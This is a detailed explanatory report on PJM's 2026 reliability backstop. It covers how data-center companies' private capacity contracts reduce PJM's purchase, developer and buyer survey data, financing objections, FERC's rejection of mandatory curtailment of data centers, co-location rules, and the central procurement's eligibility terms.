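Because of the condition on the data center's opening date, many contracts that CRA might help arrange will not reduce PJM's purchase. For example, a data center due to open in 2030 can use the matchmaking and sign with a new plant, but PJM will still buy the same amount because its target covers only 2028/29.

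PJM also limits how much the contracts in any one area can subtract. The limit is the growth in large load that PJM had forecast there between 2026 and 2028, converted into accredited capacity. This keeps PJM from subtracting demand that its forecast never included. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026) puts the growth at 2,019 MW for AEP Ohio, so the limit would not affect the hypothetical data center. In the area of PECO, the utility that serves Philadelphia, the growth is only 264 MW. If the company built the same site there and signed the same contracts, PJM would subtract at most 248 MW, less than half of what the company had bought.

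PJM's worked example uses two areas in Virginia. In one, contracts cover 130 MW of new load, and in the other they cover all 673.8 MW of the forecast growth. PJM converts these to 122.2 MW and 633.4 MW of accredited capacity and subtracts both from the target, which falls from 6,831.3 MW to 6,075.7 MW.

A single contract could matter much more if the target shrinks to 630 MW, as the Jefferies analysts cited by Howland think it might. The 564 MW in the invented example would cover about 90% of that.

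FERC's September order probably left these counting rules unchanged. FERC asked for further argument only on cost allocation, exit terms and collateral, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts and Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Procurement Proposal* (2026). The amended plan that PJM Inside Lines describes also keeps the subtraction. However, the limits for each area are likely to change once distributors report new figures for large-load growth.

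### Is a five-year contract a fair substitute?

PJM treats a five-year private contract as equal, megawatt for megawatt, to a purchase that can last up to 15 years. The difference in length matters less once the plant is built, because it will usually keep running after the first contract ends, and the owner can sell its capacity in the yearly auction or to another data center. The main risk is that a five-year contract won't persuade a lender to finance the plant, in which case PJM would have reduced its purchase for a plant that nobody builds.

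PJM also lets data center companies contract privately for some kinds of supply that it will not buy itself. For example, a developer can add batteries that use spare capacity on an existing plant's grid connection, or an owner can increase an existing plant's capacity by switching it to a more efficient fuel.

The contract also counts before the new plants are running. In the example, the data center opens during 2028/29, but Plant B doesn't open until June 2029 and Plant A until June 2030. Until then, the data center relies on the same scarce supply as everyone else. PJM's own purchase has the same drawback.

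### Who pays whom for the capacity?

A data center with a private contract stays in PJM's capacity market. Its load-serving entity still pays the auction price for capacity, and the new plant's owner generally has to sell in the yearly auction and receives that price. PJM has set no special terms for matched contracts, so the buyer and the plant's owner have to work out their own terms in addition to these payments.

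The data center company and the plant owner can lock in a price by settling the difference between the price they agreed on and the auction price. Suppose the company has promised Plant A's owner $400 per megawatt-day and the auction pays $325. The company pays the owner the $75 difference, which comes to about $10.3 million a year for 375 MW. If the auction price rises to $450, the owner pays the company $50 per megawatt-day instead. The owner ends up with $400 either way, and the company's cost also stays at $400, provided its load-serving entity passes on the auction price unchanged.

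PJM will use the same kind of settlement for the plants it selects itself, but it will spread the difference among load-serving entities instead of collecting it from one buyer.

### Why a plant cannot use both routes

CRA encourages developers to take part in both the matchmaking and the central procurement, but a plant can win a commitment through only one of them. If Plant A's owner could sell the same 375 MW to both the data center and PJM, PJM would lower its target by 375 MW because of the data center's contract, then use the same plant to fill 375 MW of what remained. PJM would count 750 MW of new supply but receive only 375 MW.

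PJM therefore rejects bids from any plant whose private contract is already reducing the target. A developer that bids before finding a private buyer makes a binding offer, which it cannot withdraw to sign with a data center while PJM is deciding. CRA removes the plant from the matchmaking if PJM selects it; otherwise, the developer can resume looking for a private buyer.

PJM's draft has no separate provision for an owner who wants to sell part of a plant's output privately to a data center and offer the rest to PJM, so it is less clear what happens to such a plant.

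The new calendar makes it riskier for a developer to try the central procurement first. A developer that bids when the window opens in March 2027 could wait ten weeks for the result. If it is rejected, CRA may have stopped making introductions by the time it is free to negotiate again, because PJM expected the matchmaking to end by May. The developer could still approach data center companies on its own, but one already close to a private deal has a good reason to finish negotiating before March.

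## Will data centers and power developers sign contracts?

In the fall of 2026, Google and Amazon each signed a 20-year contract for new nuclear output in the PJM region, apparently without CRA's help. PJM has not announced any contract that began with a CRA introduction. Companies with hundreds of projects have said they are interested, but most of their proposed plants are years from opening. One trade group also doubts that banks will lend to independent developers against a private contract.

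### What companies told PJM in the spring

The broadest evidence of interest comes from a confidential request for information that CRA ran in April and May. According to PJM's (2026) May 27 summary, CRA received 456 submissions from 119 organizations. Of these, 397 described supply projects, 47 described large loads, and 12 came from utilities.

| | Large loads | Supply projects |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 21 | 87 |
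| Average size | About 850 MW | About 350 MW |
| Median size | About 300 MW | About 200 MW |
| Ready to engage now | 91% | 72% |
| Contract of 15 years or more | 21% | 32% |
| 10 to 15 years | 21% | 33% |
| 5 to 10 years | 3% | 16% |
| Under 5 years | None listed | 5% |
| Flexible | 55% | 13% |

Buyers gave the contract length they would prefer, and power developers gave the shortest they would accept. The two sides look compatible, since about two-thirds of the supply projects need at least ten years and nearly all the buyers either want that much or are flexible. However, PJM will subtract a private contract from its own purchase even if it lasts only five years, and most of the developers would turn down a contract that short.

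The supply projects totaled about 136 gigawatts of nameplate capacity. Multiplying the number of large loads by their average size gives about 40 gigawatts of demand, so developers offered more than three times what buyers were looking for. The surplus is smaller when measured in accredited capacity, because the proposals included renewables and PJM credits solar with only 7% of its nameplate output. The demand is also concentrated in a few very large sites, since the average large load is nearly three times the size of the median one. If the companies behind two or three of those sites withdrew, much of the demand would disappear.

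PJM said in its invitation that the request was not an offer to transact (Energy Central, 2026). It also said it would use the answers to finalize the plan's design, so companies had a reason to respond even if they had no deal in mind. The published results include no prices, and a buyer who is flexible about contract length may still refuse to pay what the seller needs.

Events since the spring are also reason for caution. Utilities have lowered their forecasts of large load, Howland reported, so some of the demand was less firm than it looked. The July auction included 525 MW of new capacity, the least in ten auctions, according to Octus' *PJM 2028/29 auction clears at cap as supply shortfall persists*. But the auction is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the plants in the survey could not have opened by June 2028.

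### The data centers will be ready first

PJM wrote in its summary that developers were mainly aiming for the early 2030s, because most projects were still at an early stage of permitting. Permitting was under way for 58% of the supply projects. Another 12% were still securing a site and 11% were only concepts. Just 7% had all their permits, and 3% were under construction. (The remaining 9% were already operating. Presumably their owners want to expand them, since PJM admits only new supply to the matchmaking.)

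About 40 projects are permitted or under construction. If they are of average size, their combined nameplate capacity is about 14 gigawatts. That is substantial, but some of these plants may already have buyers.

Buyers gave latest start dates between 2026 and 2032. PJM described most of their projects as well advanced and said they wanted firm service, meaning power they can count on even when the grid is short of supply. Even if growth by 2029 is well below the 14.9 gigawatts PJM expected in April, many data centers will open before most of the proposed plants.

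The mismatch arises because power plants take longer to build than data centers. By PJM's estimates, if a very large data center and a typical gas plant were started on the same day, the data center would open more than two years before the plant. Much of the difference comes from waiting for equipment. Gas turbines take three to four years to arrive, so a developer who signs a contract in early 2027 and only then orders one would receive it in 2030 or 2031, and would still have to install and test it.

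Developers have given PJM similar dates. Tenaska, a power plant developer, objected to the original requirement that plants selected in the central procurement start running by June 2031. In comments that PJM published in May, it proposed the last quarter of 2032 for gas and other thermal plants, citing permitting, equipment lead times and transmission upgrades. For batteries, it proposed the second quarter of 2031.

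PJM then moved the deadline to June 2032 (Aurora Energy Research, 2026), which is still four to seven months earlier than Tenaska wanted for thermal plants. The same deadline applies to private contracts that reduce PJM's purchase, so the developer of a gas plant on Tenaska's schedule could sign a contract with a data center without reducing that purchase.

Batteries can come online sooner. Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources* reports that 23 batteries are planned to start operating between May 2027 and February 2030, but that permitting, construction and financing could still delay them. A battery has to recharge, so it helps less in a shortage that lasts all day.

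A data center company can still sign with a plant that opens later and rely on the grid until then. But it would be committing years ahead to a plant that won't supply power during the data center's first years of operation, so it has less reason to sign quickly.

### Are contracts the bottleneck, or construction?

Glen Thomas heads the PJM Power Providers Group, which represents power plant owners. *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026) argues that developers lack transmission and contracts with data centers. Thomas points to more than 55 gigawatts of projects that have made it through PJM's interconnection queue.

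Julia Hoos of Aurora told Allsup (2026), in *PJM's Big Experiment is About to Begin*, that the biggest barrier is how hard it still is to build new plants, even for projects with a guaranteed buyer. Hoos thinks PJM cannot on its own solve the supply chain, construction and grid connection problems.

The survey supports Hoos's side of this argument for the next few years. Only 7% of the proposed projects have all their permits, so "ready to build" overstates how far along the market is. The 55 gigawatts also overstates what a data center could rely on, because most of what PJM has cleared appears to be solar, wind and batteries. Canary Media's *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* puts those three at more than 50 gigawatts.

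Thomas still has a point about the longer run. A developer without a buyer has good reason to put off expensive steps such as reserving a turbine, so some projects may be at an early stage because nobody has agreed to buy their power. If so, more contracts in 2027 would lead to more plants in 2031 or 2032, but they would add little power in 2028.

### Will banks lend against a private contract?

The American Clean Power Association (ACP), a trade group for renewable energy and storage companies, made the most detailed objection to the matchmaking. Its comments of May 1, 2026 begin with credit risk. ACP said that under a private contract the lender depends on a single buyer, who may have no public credit rating, whereas PJM can collect the money from customers across the region.

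ACP extended this argument to the largest technology companies. It wrote that a regulated utility can recover its costs from its customers, while a technology company's capacity payments compete with all its other expenses. According to ACP, lenders have no established way to judge whether such a company can keep paying for 15 years.

ACP also objected to the lack of a standard contract. Suppose a developer promises a data center 100 MW of accredited capacity and PJM later lowers the plant's rating to 95 MW. In the central procurement, a published formula sets the penalty, so a bank can calculate the worst case in advance. The outcome in a private deal depends on the terms the two companies agreed to, so the bank's lawyers have to review each contract individually.

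Finally, ACP assumed in May that data center companies would sign mainly to avoid curtailment under PJM's connect-and-manage proposal. But PJM would have confirmed a company's exemption only after the contract was signed, and ACP argued that no bank would finance a plant on an unconfirmed benefit without costly extra guarantees. FERC has since rejected most of the curtailment plan, so avoiding curtailment is now an even weaker reason to sign.

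ACP predicted a two-tier market, in which large developers that can borrow against their whole business sign contracts and independent ones cannot. It asked PJM to publish a model contract and to certify in advance which supply would qualify. It also asked whether PJM's settlement company could act as a credit intermediary between buyer and seller.

PJM has not publicly answered this objection point by point. It left the contracts to the companies, though it could have published an optional model contract. The closest it came to a reply was the revised plan of May 27, in which PJM (2026) cited the feedback it had received and proposed running the central procurement alongside the matchmaking. A developer that cannot finance a private contract could then bid for a commitment from PJM without waiting for the matchmaking to end. The slides that Charles River Associates (2026) presented the same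 day describe the central procurement as meeting the reliability target whatever happens in the private market.

This answer was reasonable while PJM expected to buy several gigawatts, but it would be a poor one if PJM buys only the 630 MW that Jefferies considers possible. A single 840 MW combined-cycle gas plant could supply all of that, leaving every other independent developer with the private route, which ACP says banks won't finance.

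### The case for direct contracts

Supporters of direct contracts are more concerned about who bears the risk. A purchase through PJM is safer for banks because other electricity customers back the payments. In April, before ACP's comments, staff of New Jersey's utility regulator called the matchmaking period crucial for keeping new large loads out of the central procurement, where electric distributors would bear more of the risk and higher costs, in feedback that PJM (2026) collected.

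Many distributors and the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, took a similar view. In a July poll of members, published as PJM's *CIFP* (2026), seven respondents submitted identical text supporting a joint proposal from distributors and the coalition. Under that proposal, PJM would buy only for large loads that could not secure their own contracts, and the companies supplying those loads would take on the payments and collateral.

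Direct contracts also avoid the expense of a higher capacity auction price, which goes to every existing plant as well as the new ones. Brent Nelson of the consultancy Ascend Analytics told Allsup that the only way to avoid paying existing plants more is to direct money specifically to new supply, through state-sponsored purchases or private contracts.

In one respect, a private contract can make a plant easier to finance than PJM's central procurement would. Tenaska pointed out that the central procurement covers only capacity, so the plant's energy income would still vary with the market, and lenders would treat that income as a risk. A data center company can agree to buy both energy and capacity, which further weakens ACP's objection when the buyer is as creditworthy as Google or Amazon.

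### Utilities are not ready to take part

Eleven utilities from seven states responded to the spring survey. They supported the matchmaking in principle, but according to PJM's summary, they lack the tariffs, cost recovery arrangements and regulatory approvals they would need to participate.

A tariff is the approved set of prices and terms for a group of customers. A utility that signs a 15-year contract to serve a data center needs a tariff that charges the data center for the new plant and protects the utility if the data center closes early. Without such a tariff, the utility's other customers could have to pay for the plant, or its shareholders could if the state refuses to let the utility pass the cost on. The utilities also said they would have to change their credit rules.

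The utilities estimated that they would need six to twelve months to get ready, and in some cases longer. If they started in May 2026, the faster ones would be ready between November 2026 and May 2027. PJM expected the matchmaking to end between February and May 2027, so some utilities will probably miss it entirely. That would remove buyers that banks already trust and that could have combined the needs of several smaller data centers. Technology companies could still sign contracts directly with power plants.

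### Has the matchmaking produced any contracts?

PJM has not published how many companies answered the request for proposals by July 21, how many introductions CRA has made, or whether any introduction led to a contract. On October 29, PJM Inside Lines described the work only as ongoing. Because CRA keeps the companies' plans confidential, negotiations could be well advanced without the public knowing.

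The two best-documented contracts for new supply in the region involve Constellation, which owns nuclear plants. On September 30, Constellation (2026) announced a 20-year agreement with Amazon that adds 190 MW at the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland. The agreement will also extend the plant's operating life and support $3 billion of investment, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026).

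Google's agreement followed on October 6 and is much larger. In Google's statement, *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, Corio (2026) says Constellation will add 890 MW by upgrading 11 reactors at six plants in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The upgrades will modernize turbines, steam generators and digital controls so that each reactor produces more power. Google expects all the upgrades to be finished before the end of 2032, years sooner than a new reactor of similar size, and says other customers will pay none of the cost.

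Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* values the deal at $4.3 billion, or about $4.8 million for each added megawatt. At the July auction price of $325 per megawatt-day, a fully accredited megawatt would earn about $2.4 million over 20 years. The owner can also sell the energy, which is worth a lot for a plant that runs around the clock, but the auction offers no commitment comparable to Google's 20-year one.

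*FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the wider arrangement also includes a 15-year agreement the companies signed for 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants. That would be three times the added output, and it would not relieve the region's shortage.

Neither contract appears to have come from the matchmaking. Google's statement doesn't mention it, and the timing makes a connection unlikely, because CRA planned its first matches for August, at most two months before the Amazon announcement. The companies also had little need to be introduced, since Constellation, Google and Amazon had all belonged to the coalition whose backstop design PJM's board asked its staff to consider in January.

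The two deals show that the richest buyers will sign for 20 years without PJM's help. They don't resolve ACP's objection, because Constellation is the kind of large company that ACP expected to succeed. It also has other sources of money, including a conditional federal loan commitment of up to $5 billion for expanding its nuclear output, according to its *Powering America's Clean and Reliable Energy Future*. An independent developer with one gas project and an unrated buyer is in a very different position.

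It is also unclear how much of the 1,080 MW will reduce PJM's own purchase. Both contracts exceed the five-year minimum, but any upgrade that Constellation finishes in the second half of 2032 would miss PJM's June deadline. Google and Amazon would also have to show that the data centers they are buying for will open by the 2028/29 delivery year. PJM will subtract private contracts when it sets its final target in April 2027, and the amount it subtracts may be the first public measure of how many companies have signed.

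## Must technology companies supply their own power?

No federal rule requires a data center company in the PJM region to bring its own power supply. The White House expects companies to do so, and seven large technology companies have made a nonbinding promise to. To give companies a practical incentive, PJM proposed that data centers without matching supply would have to cut their power use before other customers in a shortage. FERC rejected that proposal on October 9, 2026.

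### What the companies promised the White House

The January principles would have charged the emergency purchase to data centers that had neither secured new supply of their own nor committed to curtailment. *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), a White House fact sheet from March, states the aim more bluntly: technology companies would "pay for the associated power and infrastructure — whether they use it or not".

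President Trump said in the State of the Union address that technology firms would "provide for their own power needs", Inside Climate News reported. A week later, on March 4, the White House released the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Seven leading technology companies agreed to "build, bring, or buy" power for their largest data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades those sites need, according to *White House's "BYOG" policy creates opportunities*, an article by the law firm McDermott.

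The companies also agreed to negotiate separate electricity rates with utilities and state governments, Power Magazine reported, and to pay those rates even if they don't use the power. This is probably the most valuable part of the pledge for other customers, but it has no effect until a company and a utility agree on a rate and the state approves it.

Much of the industry has also not signed the pledge. The pledge has seven signatories, but 21 organizations described planned large loads in PJM's spring survey, so at least 14 of those organizations probably had not signed.

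### Three ways to bring new capacity

A data center company can build a power plant on its own site, contract for a new plant elsewhere in the PJM region, or commit to reducing demand. PJM uses the term "bring your own new capacity" for both kinds of new plant and for some forms of demand reduction.

An on-site plant reduces what the data center draws from the grid, but the company then depends heavily on one plant and needs another source when that plant breaks down. If the company instead contracts with a plant elsewhere, that plant feeds the grid and the data center draws from the grid as usual. PJM's matchmaking mainly serves companies that want such a contract.

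A company that commits to reducing demand might postpone some of its computing or switch to batteries during a shortage. This lowers the peak demand that the region's plants have to meet, though it adds no new plant. PJM also accepts some measures that states prefer. In an August letter to state legislators, PJM (2026) wrote that its backstop proposal incorporated New Jersey legislation on "peak shaving" (cutting demand at the busiest hours).

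PJM set out detailed rules for new capacity in an August 13 filing with FERC. As Patel reported, PJM defined new capacity as a quantity of megawatts rather than a particular plant, so data centers could combine or share plants, as they can in the matchmaking.

PJM wanted the capacity to be "new and not repackaged". The owner would generally have to offer it in PJM's capacity auctions for ten consecutive years and accept the auction price. This would keep the plant available to the region, but it is a heavier commitment than PJM asks for in the backstop, where a five-year contract is enough to reduce PJM's own purchase.

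PJM wrote in its August letter to legislators that large loads have to bring their own new generation "to get firm, reliable service". A company could still connect without new supply if it accepted the risk of having its power curtailed.

### Data centers beside power plants

FERC has separate rules for co-located load, its term for data centers that connect to the grid through a power plant's own connection. FERC's definition, which FERC (2026) repeated in a June order on large loads, covers existing plants as well as planned ones. A data center can therefore qualify without adding to the region's supply, for example by connecting to an old nuclear plant.

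On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's terms for these sites were unreasonable. According to FERC's announcement, PJM had no suitable transmission service for customers that can control how much co-located load draws from the grid. FERC ordered PJM to create three new services. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) explains that the customer, often a utility acting for the data center, must choose one of them, use the existing network service, or separate the site entirely from PJM's grid.

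| Option | What the data center can draw from the grid |
|---|---|
| Existing network service | Its full demand, on firm terms, after the necessary grid upgrades |
| Interim non-firm service | Interruptible power until those upgrades are complete |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount, on firm terms |
| Non-firm contract demand | A limited amount, which PJM can interrupt |
| Separation from the grid | Nothing |

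Firm contract demand is the most novel of these. In an example from Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, a 1,000 MW data center beside 900 MW of generation buys 100 MW of firm service. It needs protective equipment that keeps it from drawing more than that from the grid, so if the plant fails, the data center has to cut its power use to 100 MW or use its own backup.

The interim service is mainly useful to companies that want power quickly. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* notes that without it, a large data center would probably have to wait for all the upgrades it needs to be finished.

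FERC also told PJM to change how it charges for sites with generation "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the connection. PJM's rules had let utilities subtract an unlimited amount of load at such sites before calculating transmission charges. The utility serving a 600 MW data center with a 500 MW plant behind the meter could pay for only 100 MW of transmission, although the site might need all 600 MW from the grid if the plant failed. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), FERC found that applying these rules to large loads shifts costs to other customers and makes it harder to keep enough supply.

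In April 2026, FERC accepted part of PJM's response and rejected the rest. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on June 18, set certain rates and terms for the three new services (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). It also limited the load that a utility can subtract at one location to 50 MW. PJM had wanted to apply the limit to the generator's size instead, but FERC refused, the National Law Review reported.

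A company that builds beside a power plant is therefore legally required to take a suitable service or leave the grid, but not to add new supply.

### How connect and manage would have worked

PJM designed "connect and manage" for all new large loads, wherever they are. These loads could connect before enough new supply existed, but PJM could have their demand reduced early in a shortage. The August 13 filing called the arrangement the Interim Resource Adequacy Service and scheduled it to begin in June 2027.

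According to Patel and the American Public Power Association, the plan would have worked as follows:

1. Utilities would report every large load to a central registry, including its location, opening date, peak demand and new capacity. PJM would count some affiliated buildings within a mile of each other as one load, presumably so that a company could not avoid the rules by dividing its site.
2. PJM would compare the demand of large loads opening after June 1, 2027 with the new capacity they had brought. If a 600 MW data center had covered 400 MW, the other 200 MW would be open to curtailment.
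3. In a shortage, PJM would first use the available power plants, call on customers who cut their use in response to energy prices, and stop some trades with neighboring grids.
4. If that was not enough, PJM would tell each zone to reduce demand in proportion to its share of the uncovered large load. If PJM needed 1,000 MW and one zone had 30% of the uncovered load, that zone would have to cut 300 MW.
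5. PJM would turn next to the customers it pays to cut their use in emergencies.

PJM's last resort is a "manual load dump", in which utilities cut power to whole areas. PJM's *A Reliability Framework for Rapid Large Load Growth* places that step in the most severe of three emergency levels and the new curtailment service in the mildest. Data centers without their own supply would therefore have cut back long before utilities began a load dump.

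PJM also proposed paying large loads that had to cut their power use. The payment would be at most half the penalty rate that PJM charges a power plant for failing to deliver in an emergency.

It is hard to judge how many companies would have bought new supply to avoid interruptions. Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, told FERC that PJM would reduce load only when grid conditions required it. A data center with good backup generators might have decided that a few interruptions were cheaper than a long contract for part of a power plant. But most of the buyers in PJM's spring survey wanted firm service, and many would probably have paid something for an exemption.

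A second part of the filing was meant to protect other customers even if no data center ever had to cut its use. Starting with the 2029/30 delivery year, PJM would leave new large loads without their own supply out of the demand curve in its capacity auction, so their demand would not raise the auction price for everyone else. PJM would include them once they had brought new capacity or received a share of what PJM bought through the backstop.

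### How the plan changed between 2025 and August 2026

In 2025, PJM had proposed a similar idea, mandatory curtailment for what it called "non-capacity-backed load", but withdrew it after wide opposition. Its members debated alternatives until late November but could not agree on one, according to Policy Gradients' *Standby, or Stand Firm*, a newsletter series on data centers and the grid.

The board then chose its own plan. Large loads would have to bring their own capacity or accept curtailment at PJM's request (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*, 2026). PJM began working out the details in March, and on May 19 the board moved the work into the same fast-track process as the backstop. PJM (2026) told FERC in a July report that PJM, its market monitor and its members had submitted 24 proposals, 11 of them on how to serve large loads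 when supply is short.

In June PJM dropped mandatory curtailment again. Several participants had questioned PJM's legal authority to impose it, and PJM wanted to avoid a long court fight. PJM's revised proposal kept only a public registry and a voluntary program. States would use the registry to decide which customers should cut back first. PJM warned that if they did not, households might bear a disproportionate share of emergency power cuts.

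The board reversed this decision in July. It cited the worsening supply outlook and told PJM's staff to file a plan that included both the registry and mandatory curtailment (PJM, 2026). The choice is understandable, because the latest auction had just fallen short again and a voluntary program might have produced very little. But PJM was now asking FERC to approve the kind of authority it had considered legally risky only weeks before.

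### Why FERC rejected it

In its October 9 order, FERC accepted the registry and PJM's definition of a large load but rejected the curtailment service and the bring-your-own-capacity rules. According to the Troutman Energy Report, FERC rejected them because parts of the plan appeared to lie outside its jurisdiction and PJM had not shown that the rest was reasonable and free of undue discrimination. Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result but wrote separately.

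The jurisdiction problem comes from the Federal Power Act, which gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and leaves retail sales to the states. Data centers usually buy electricity at retail. When PJM decides that data centers should cut back before households, it in effect ranks retail customers, which is normally a state's job. Howland reported that FERC considered the plan an intrusion on state jurisdiction.

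PJM could counter that it was setting terms for using the transmission grid, and that the effect on retail customers was secondary. Its June proposal quoted *New York v. FERC*, a 2002 Supreme Court decision that found nothing in the law limiting FERC's transmission authority to the wholesale market.

FERC's co-location orders show where this argument may work better. The new non-firm services also let PJM interrupt a data center's power, but the customer chooses to take them. Connect and manage would have made every new large load without its own supply subject to curtailment, whether or not its owner agreed.

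The discrimination concern applies, for example, to two identical 300 MW data centers without their own supply, one opening in May 2027 and the other in July. Both would put the same strain on the grid, but only the second would face curtailment. PJM's best answer is that new large loads are causing the shortage. In its August filing, PJM attributes about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030 to data centers. That is a strong reason to treat data centers differently from households, but a weaker reason to treat the two data centers differently from each other.

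FERC objected to PJM's authority to curtail data centers and to its justification for doing so. It did not decide that curtailment is a bad way to handle a shortage, so Gayed's headline, "FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage", overstates the ruling's scope. A state could still require curtailment, and SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) quotes a news report that the order left the issue "largely in the hands of states".

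The plan to leave these loads out of the auction's demand curve seems to have failed too, since FERC accepted only the definition and the registry. That would explain why consumer advocates were still asking PJM in November to remove data centers from the next auction's forecast.

### What incentive is left?

Under PJM's capacity auction, a company has little reason to bring its own supply, because it still pays for capacity like everyone else and gets the same reliability if its competitors pay for new plants instead.

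The backstop may give technology companies a stronger reason to supply their own power. A company that contracts for new supply may avoid part of the backstop's cost, depending on how PJM and the states divide it.

The co-location orders reward data centers for accepting interruptions, even if they add no supply. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* (2026), non-firm service, which can be interrupted, carries no charge for generation capacity. At the July auction price, a co-located data center with 100 MW of peak demand would save about $11 million a year by choosing this service. Willkie notes that FERC included an "anti-toggling" rule to stop customers from switching between firm and non-firm service to exploit conditions in the capacity market.

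Some companies will buy new supply for their own reasons, such as a predictable price, a promise to the White House, or better relations with the communities where they build. Gayed points out that Google and Constellation announced their nuclear agreement three days before FERC's ruling, with no mandate in place. The curtailment plan was still pending, so Google may have hoped to earn an exemption. That was probably not the main motive, because companies rarely put together an agreement that large in the eight weeks after a regulatory filing.

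For a smaller data center developer, which has less money and faces less public attention, the loss of the curtailment plan probably matters more.

States could restore the incentive by approving a cheaper rate for data centers that agree to interruptions, or by requiring utilities to reduce large loads before cutting off homes. The registry would help by showing regulators which large loads exist and what supply they have brought. PJM proposed a public list in June, but it would now publish only combined figures and give state regulators access to the registry if they keep it confidential.

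PJM's states share one grid. If Ohio required its data centers to cut their power use before other customers and Virginia did not, Ohio's data centers would protect customers in both states during a regional shortage. A state that competes for data centers may therefore not want to be the first to adopt such a rule.

### Could PJM make data centers wait?

PJM's market monitor thinks PJM should not connect data centers that it cannot serve reliably. During the 2025 talks, the monitor proposed a queue for large loads, in which each data center would wait until there was enough generation and transmission to supply it. PJM's board chose a different approach. On November 25, 2025, the monitor filed a complaint with FERC.

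The monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM already has the authority to make large data centers wait, and to order PJM to write this into its rules, according to a summary by New York's reliability council (NYSRC, *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint*, 2026). The monitor argued that PJM must provide reliable service to all its customers, and that connecting data centers without enough supply makes service worse for everyone else. According to Energy Central (2026), the monitor believes PJM's failure to use this authority forces everyone to invent workarounds instead of dealing with the cause.

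Few companies supported the complaint. The Data Center Coalition and the PJM Power Providers Group jointly asked FERC to dismiss it, RTO Insider reported. Constellation, Talen, the utility FirstEnergy and the Electric Power Supply Association filed protests. Opponents argued that the monitor had not shown that PJM was violating any reliability standard. They also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because a queue would delay data centers and reduce the demand that keeps capacity prices high.

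Some opponents had reasons other than commercial interest. The Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club agreed that data centers threaten reliability and affordability, but they thought the request was too vague and would interfere with state authority. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed with the monitor that PJM has no good way to moderate the growth, but opposed "rationing" connections. He wanted PJM to bring new plants online faster and encourage data centers to be flexible.

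Consumer advocates from five states sided with the monitor, arguing that if PJM can never refuse a connection, its review of utilities' requests is little more than a formality. New Jersey's utility regulator added that states cannot handle the problem alone, because a data center in one state affects costs and reliability in the others.

FERC unanimously denied the complaint on March 23, 2026. It found that the monitor had not proved that PJM's rules were unreasonable or that PJM was breaking them. FERC wrote that national reliability standards require PJM to calculate how much capacity it needs and to identify shortfalls, but they do not require PJM to fix them. It called the complaint "procedurally inadequate" and said the rejection had nothing to do with how serious the issues were.

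FERC ruled only that the monitor had failed to prove its case, not that PJM must connect every data center. It expected to deal with large loads in other proceedings, including one on PJM's coming proposal for connect and manage. FERC rejected most of that proposal in October, leaving PJM with no approved way to delay data centers for lack of power plants or to make them cut their power use first.

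The advocates' case for a queue looks stronger after October. In March, PJM could still argue that curtailment would protect other customers without delaying data centers. But a queue would probably face some of the same legal objections, since refusing to serve a retail customer affects it at least as much as occasionally interrupting its service.

PJM's next attempt is to reform the connection process itself. After the Department of Energy pressed FERC to speed up connections, FERC ordered regional grid operators in June to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones, according to the law firm White & Case. PJM responded on November 16 with a plan to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

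A joint review could help PJM notice early if a data center and the plant meant to serve it will not be ready at the same time, but it would not by itself require the data center to have a plant. Under the schedule FERC set in June, other parties have 30 days to comment, so the case will continue until at least mid-December.

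## What does PJM buy itself if too few contracts are signed?

PJM would buy accredited capacity from new power plants, batteries and demand response, in commitments that can last 15 years and end in May 2043. Each seller names its own price, but PJM limits the average price of everything it selects to $555 per megawatt-day, compared with $325 in the July capacity auction.

PJM's board settled most of the rules for this central procurement on July 27, and PJM added details in a draft manual a month later. The version PJM filed in October keeps the 15-year term and the $555 limit, according to PJM Inside Lines, but it still needs FERC's approval.

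### What counts as new?

A seller must offer new generating or storage equipment and have the rights to feed its power into the grid. PJM accepts newly built plants, capacity increases at existing plants, and closed plants returned to service. A new plant may also take over the grid rights of an old one if the old plant's owner had closed it or announced its closure by April 10, 2026. PJM published its first proposal that day, so the cutoff presumably stops owners from closing a plant just to sell its replacement at a better price.

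PJM does not accept postponed retirements, renewed operating licenses, or old plants that a federal order or a special contract is keeping open. The drawback of this "new only" rule is that a plant that stays open is as useful in a shortage as a new one and available much sooner. In June, Aurora Energy Research expected the retirement of a single coal plant, Rockport, to more than offset the additions it foresaw for the 2028/29 auction. But if PJM paid owners to cancel retirements, the owner of any old plant could announce a retirement and wait for an offer.

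Demand response must come from sites that have not sold it to PJM before, unless the customer has since installed new generation or batteries there. The seller also needs customers to sign agreements that cover most of the megawatts it offers for the full 15 years. Few businesses can predict how much electricity they will be able to give up in 2043, so this condition will probably keep most of them out.

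Every project, including any grid upgrades it needs, must be ready to start by June 1, 2032, a year later than PJM proposed in April. A developer that wins in May 2027 would have about five years, roughly how long PJM thinks it takes to build a large gas plant.

To qualify, a developer that gave notice it would offer a plant in July's ordinary capacity auction must also have offered it there and failed to sell it. Without this rule, a developer could hold a plant back, widen the shortfall, and then sell the same plant to PJM at a higher price.

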